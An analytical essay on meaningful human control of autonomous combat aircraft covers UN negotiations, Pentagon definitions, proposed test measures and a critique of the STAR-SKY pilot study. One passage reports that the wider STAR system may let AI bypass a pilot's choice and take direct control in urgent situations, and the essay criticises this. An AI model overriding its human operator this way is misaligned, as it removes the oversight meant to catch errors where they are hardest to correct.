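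The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The agreed elements require human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with international law, and they specify how people exercise both. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted a treaty because humans must always remain in control. Russia also called human control important, but said that each state should choose its own forms and methods, which would leave nothing to measure across countries.

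The wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In another United Nations transcript, from the last day of the expert group, Turkey said that the text did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. That reading would cover much of what the Air Force calls "pilot-defined parameters".

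The chair's remarks that day also help to classify CCA. People can determine a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. But if they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as a LAWS. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend the weapon to do, while the UN description depends on what a system is capable of. A CCA whose software could select and attack targets by itself, but which the Air Force intended to use only with a pilot's consent, might therefore be a LAWS under the UN description and semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

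The review conference in November did not turn these elements into law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, but that Russia held up the negotiations and the United States did not support binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument remained possible, but the Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity. For at least the next two years, the countries that fly CCA will mostly set the standards for them.

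Two of those countries have taken positions that bear on trials described earlier. Australia argued in a 2019 working paper for the talks that control over a weapon builds up in layers, from law and design through testing and training to the limits for a particular mission. On that view, the order to fire over Woomera was only the last layer of control over the MQ-28, and the people who wrote the test plan supplied another. France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said the same year that France would not leave the decision to kill to a fully autonomous machine. The French experiments on aircrew matter to that position because, before training, the aircrew were no better than chance at judging drones' proposals. A French officer who judged no better than that would still be making the decision, as Parly wanted, but the officer's judgement would add almost nothing to it.

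### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control". In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a much-discussed definition of the term with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts responsibility for its effects.

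Neither condition requires a person to press a button just before the shot. Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to attack two aircraft that are approaching a tanker, and the CCA fires three minutes later. In the meantime, one of the aircraft may turn for home, answer an identification signal or pass close to an airliner, any of which would probably matter to the pilot. The engagement meets the tracking condition if the software would hold fire in such cases or alert a pilot who still had time to stop the attack. It fails if the CCA would fire regardless, even if a human deliberately ordered the attack.

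The pilot who gave the order meets the tracing condition only if they understood what it would do. The pilot would need to know how the software determines that a contact is still the same aircraft after a turn, and what the CCA does if the link fails. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting, the tactical director did not realise that the order to ready the launchers would fire a missile. The launch traces to that order, but the director did not understand it well enough to meet the condition. An investigator might also consider the commanders who had left the batteries in automatic mode, but they would meet the condition only if they knew how easily that could go wrong.

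Testers can measure tracking by changing the situation after the pilot orders an attack. In a hypothetical trial, a pilot orders 50 simulated attacks, and before each shot something changes that should stop the attack. The software stops 30 attacks by itself. In 12 of the other 20, the change is visible on the pilot's display, and the pilot stops nine of those. Together, the pilot and software stop 39 of 50 attacks, or 78%. The pilot stops 75% of the attacks where the change was visible, but only 45% of all those the software missed, because the display didn't show the change in eight of them. More training could help pilots catch the three visible changes that were missed, but catching the other eight would require better sensors or a better display.

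Understanding is easier to test. Before a flight, an examiner could describe 20 situations and ask the pilot what the CCA will do in each, then run the same situations through the mission software. A pilot who predicts only 12 of the 20 correctly does not yet know what an order will cause. Examiners would have to repeat the test with every significant software update.

### From requirements to measurements

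The rules and the two conditions suggest six things to measure:

| Requirement | Measurement | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | Usable seconds between the evidence appearing and the last moment at which a refusal works | The pilot may spend the time on something else |
| Information to judge | Share of wrong proposals that experts can detect on the same display without time pressure | Real decoys may be better than the test's |
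| Power to refuse | Share of refusals that stop the weapon, including late ones and ones sent over a weak link | Pilots may expect trouble from superiors if they refuse |
| Catching errors | Catch rate, together with the share of sound proposals accepted | The test's errors may be too obvious or too frequent |
| Capacity when it matters | Workload in the seconds around each decision | The pilot may be relaxed because he or she isn't checking |
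| Understanding | Share of correct predictions of what the aircraft will do | The pilot may forget under pressure |

The time shown in a log can be longer than the time the pilot can use. If a proposal appears 30 seconds before the chance to shoot expires, the log shows a 30-second window. But if the pilot spends the first 13 seconds finishing an evasive turn, and a reply takes two seconds to reach the aircraft, only 15 seconds are usable. Testers should report the shortest windows as well as the average.

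The measure of information is necessary because a display can be clear but wrong. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, four US Air Force officers (Browne, Harp and colleagues) describe sensor displays that show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, and tracks where there is no aircraft. They write that experienced pilots can recognise when information is unreliable and look for more. The officers are sceptical of autonomous combat aircraft, and they base this claim about pilots on professional experience, without figures for how often pilots succeed. If they are right, a CCA pilot needs access to the conflicting evidence behind a clear display. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this by asking for data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel. But its specific requirements for the operator's interface mostly concern the state of the weapon, which a pilot can know exactly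 without knowing what the CCA is aiming at.

The technical side of a pilot's power to refuse an attack is easy to test. Testers could have pilots send refusals at random moments, including some just before weapon release, and count how many arrive in time. The social side is harder to test. A pilot who stops three attacks that turn out to have been sound may get a reputation for losing the squadron targets, and may then refuse less often. Logs of refusals over several months might show this, but a simulator session would not.

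Showing that pilots reliably catch wrong proposals takes many trials. A pilot with a true catch rate of only 74% would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, testers would need to see 59 wrong proposals caught in a row, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. For a rate of at least 99%, they would need 299. Spreading the trials over many pilots makes this practical, but the result then describes the group and may not reveal a weak pilot.

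Workload measurements are most useful for identifying when a pilot's judgement gets worse. Suppose a pilot faces ten wrong proposals during quiet patrols and ten while evading missiles, and catches nine of the first ten and four of the second. The overall catch rate is 65%, but the pilot's judgement is fairly good in one situation and poor in the other. Testers might not know which situations to separate unless they measure workload. With those measurements, they could tell commanders to send the pilot no proposals when workload exceeds a certain level, or to route them to somebody at a console.

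Workload evidence by itself can therefore show that an operator could not have exercised judgement. If four requests arrive together and each check takes longer than the time available, the approvals are not meaningful, whatever legal term is applied to them. Workload evidence can't show that the operator did exercise judgement, because a person who approves every request without checking it also has a light workload, spare time and short response times.

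### The STAR-SKY testbed

Researchers have started to build simulators for studying this kind of control. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-SKY (Sharing Task with Autonomous Resources), a testbed from the defence company Thales, the French air academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The team cites Directive 3000.09 and wants to find out how to move tasks between a pilot and AI while keeping human control meaningful.

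Each pilot flies a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission to destroy several ground targets. The pilot must also refuel in the air, keep out of no-fly zones, avoid missiles, handle the radio and use data from a drone. Each pilot flies six sessions, two in each of three conditions. In the reference condition, the pilot has no help. In the manual condition, the pilot can switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the dynamic condition, an AI agent recommends taking over, and the pilot can accept or reject this.

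After each session the pilot completes the NASA-TLX and questionnaires on stress and awareness of the situation. A smartwatch, a chest belt and a contactless radar track heart and breathing signals, and a band on the forehead measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The published averages come from a pilot study:

| | No help | Autopilot | AI recommends taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
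| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Perceived complexity (out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

Workload fell while performance and alertness rose. Paul and colleagues conclude that sharing tasks dynamically reduces mental demand and helps pilots focus on critical tasks. The rise in alertness is welcome because people often become less attentive when they hand work over to a machine.

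The sample was probably tiny. The paper does not give the number of participants, but its average performance scores and questionnaire ratings are consistent with multiples of one eighth (14.37 is 115 / 8, for example). That would fit eight flights in each condition, such as four people flying each condition twice. With three targets per flight, the missed strikes would then be 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, and the AI would have beaten an ordinary autopilot by a single strike. The paper also lists the sessions in the order reference, manual, dynamic, and then the same again. If people flew them in that order, they always had some practice in the other two conditions before the dynamic one, on a mission that hardly changed.

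A more basic limitation for the question of command is that the AI recommended who should control altitude and heading, but did not propose targets. A pilot who accepts such a recommendation gives up some steering, which may well free attention for the strike. The paper does not report how often pilots rejected recommendations or whether any were wrong, so it does not show how often they caught wrong ones.

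With little rebuilding, the testbed could show whether pilots notice errors in the drone's data. Participants already make decisions from that data, so the team could put a false position or a misidentified vehicle into some missions and record who noticed. The sensors would show how busy each pilot was at that moment. Paul and colleagues suggest adding measures such as warnings before control changes hands and the percentage of takeovers. Those would describe how control moves between pilot and machine, but not whether the pilot was right to hand it over.

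The paper sensibly recommends that AI take the fast physical tasks while people remain responsible for goals, trade-offs between values and interpreting the situation, with AI combining the sensor data for them. But the combined picture shapes how people interpret the situation. The paper also says that in urgent situations the wider STAR system may let AI bypass the human's choice and take direct control. This would suspend the human control that the system is designed to preserve, in the situations where an error is hardest to correct.

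### Judgement exercised in advance

People who defend advance limits have a good argument against requiring a last-second human decision. A planner who sets the limits the day before can consult maps, flight schedules and a lawyer, while a pilot who gets a request during a fight may have ten seconds. The Patriot crew had about a minute to judge the Tornado and still fired at it. If late approvals often involve little real judgement, a rule that requires them may replace a careful decision with a hurried one, and may also let everyone else in the chain feel less responsible.

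But limits are reliable only while the facts behind them remain true. Suppose airliners or friendly aircraft stray into a box at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters during an authorisation of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/120), which is about 0.3% for 20 seconds and 8% for ten minutes. Both authorisations may have been equally sound when given, but the longer one needs software that can recognise the intruder, or a person who is still watching.

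An air force could use such a calculation to decide how long an authorisation should last. An hour could be reasonable over an empty ocean, where strays might appear once a month, but even two minutes might be too long near a civil air route. This would let outsiders examine judgement made in advance, which the phrase "pilot-defined parameters" alone does not. The calculation relies on an estimate of how often strays appear, and wars often change traffic patterns.

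Early and late decisions can also be combined. A commander can restrict the area and the type of target, and a pilot can still select the individual aircraft and consent to the shot. The Australian idea of layers supports this arrangement, as long as strong control at one layer isn't used to excuse a lack of control at another. Testers could remove the pilot's approval from half of the simulated missions and compare the number of wrong shots. If it makes no difference, the approval adds no protection beyond the commander's limits, and the air force should either improve the pilot's information or stop describing the approval as a safeguard.

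### Thresholds and the cost of delay

When a programme must reach a number, people are tempted to reach it the easy way. If a rule required a proposal to stay on the screen for eight seconds, designers could comply even if the pilot spent those seconds dealing with the radio. If it required a low workload score, they could remove information from the display. A required catch rate is harder to meet without real checking, but testers could still use decoys that are easy to spot, or pilots could learn from colleagues which of the test's targets are false. Having testers from outside the programme choose new errors would help.

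The more serious objection is that a minimum time could delay a defensive launch until it is too late to save the people under attack. For example, a missile 20 kilometres from an F-22 and closing at 1,000 metres per second will arrive in 20 seconds. If a CCA must launch an interceptor at least eight seconds before that, the pilot has 12 seconds to decide. A pilot who is busy for the first five seconds and then must spend ten examining the proposal will approve the launch three seconds too late. The Pentagon's directive allows for this kind of problem by exempting some supervised defensive weapons from senior review and stating that reducing failures does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets.

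This justifies different rules for different shots, but not exempting defensive ones from measurement. Patriot was a defensive weapon too, and both of its fatal errors in 2003 began with something that looked like an incoming missile. When a shot leaves no time for a human check, the evidence has to be how often the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, how narrow the conditions for firing are, and whether the person who switched the mode on understood those conditions. An attack on a distant aircraft that threatens nobody at that moment usually leaves more time, and an air force would have a much weaker excuse for not giving the pilot enough of it.
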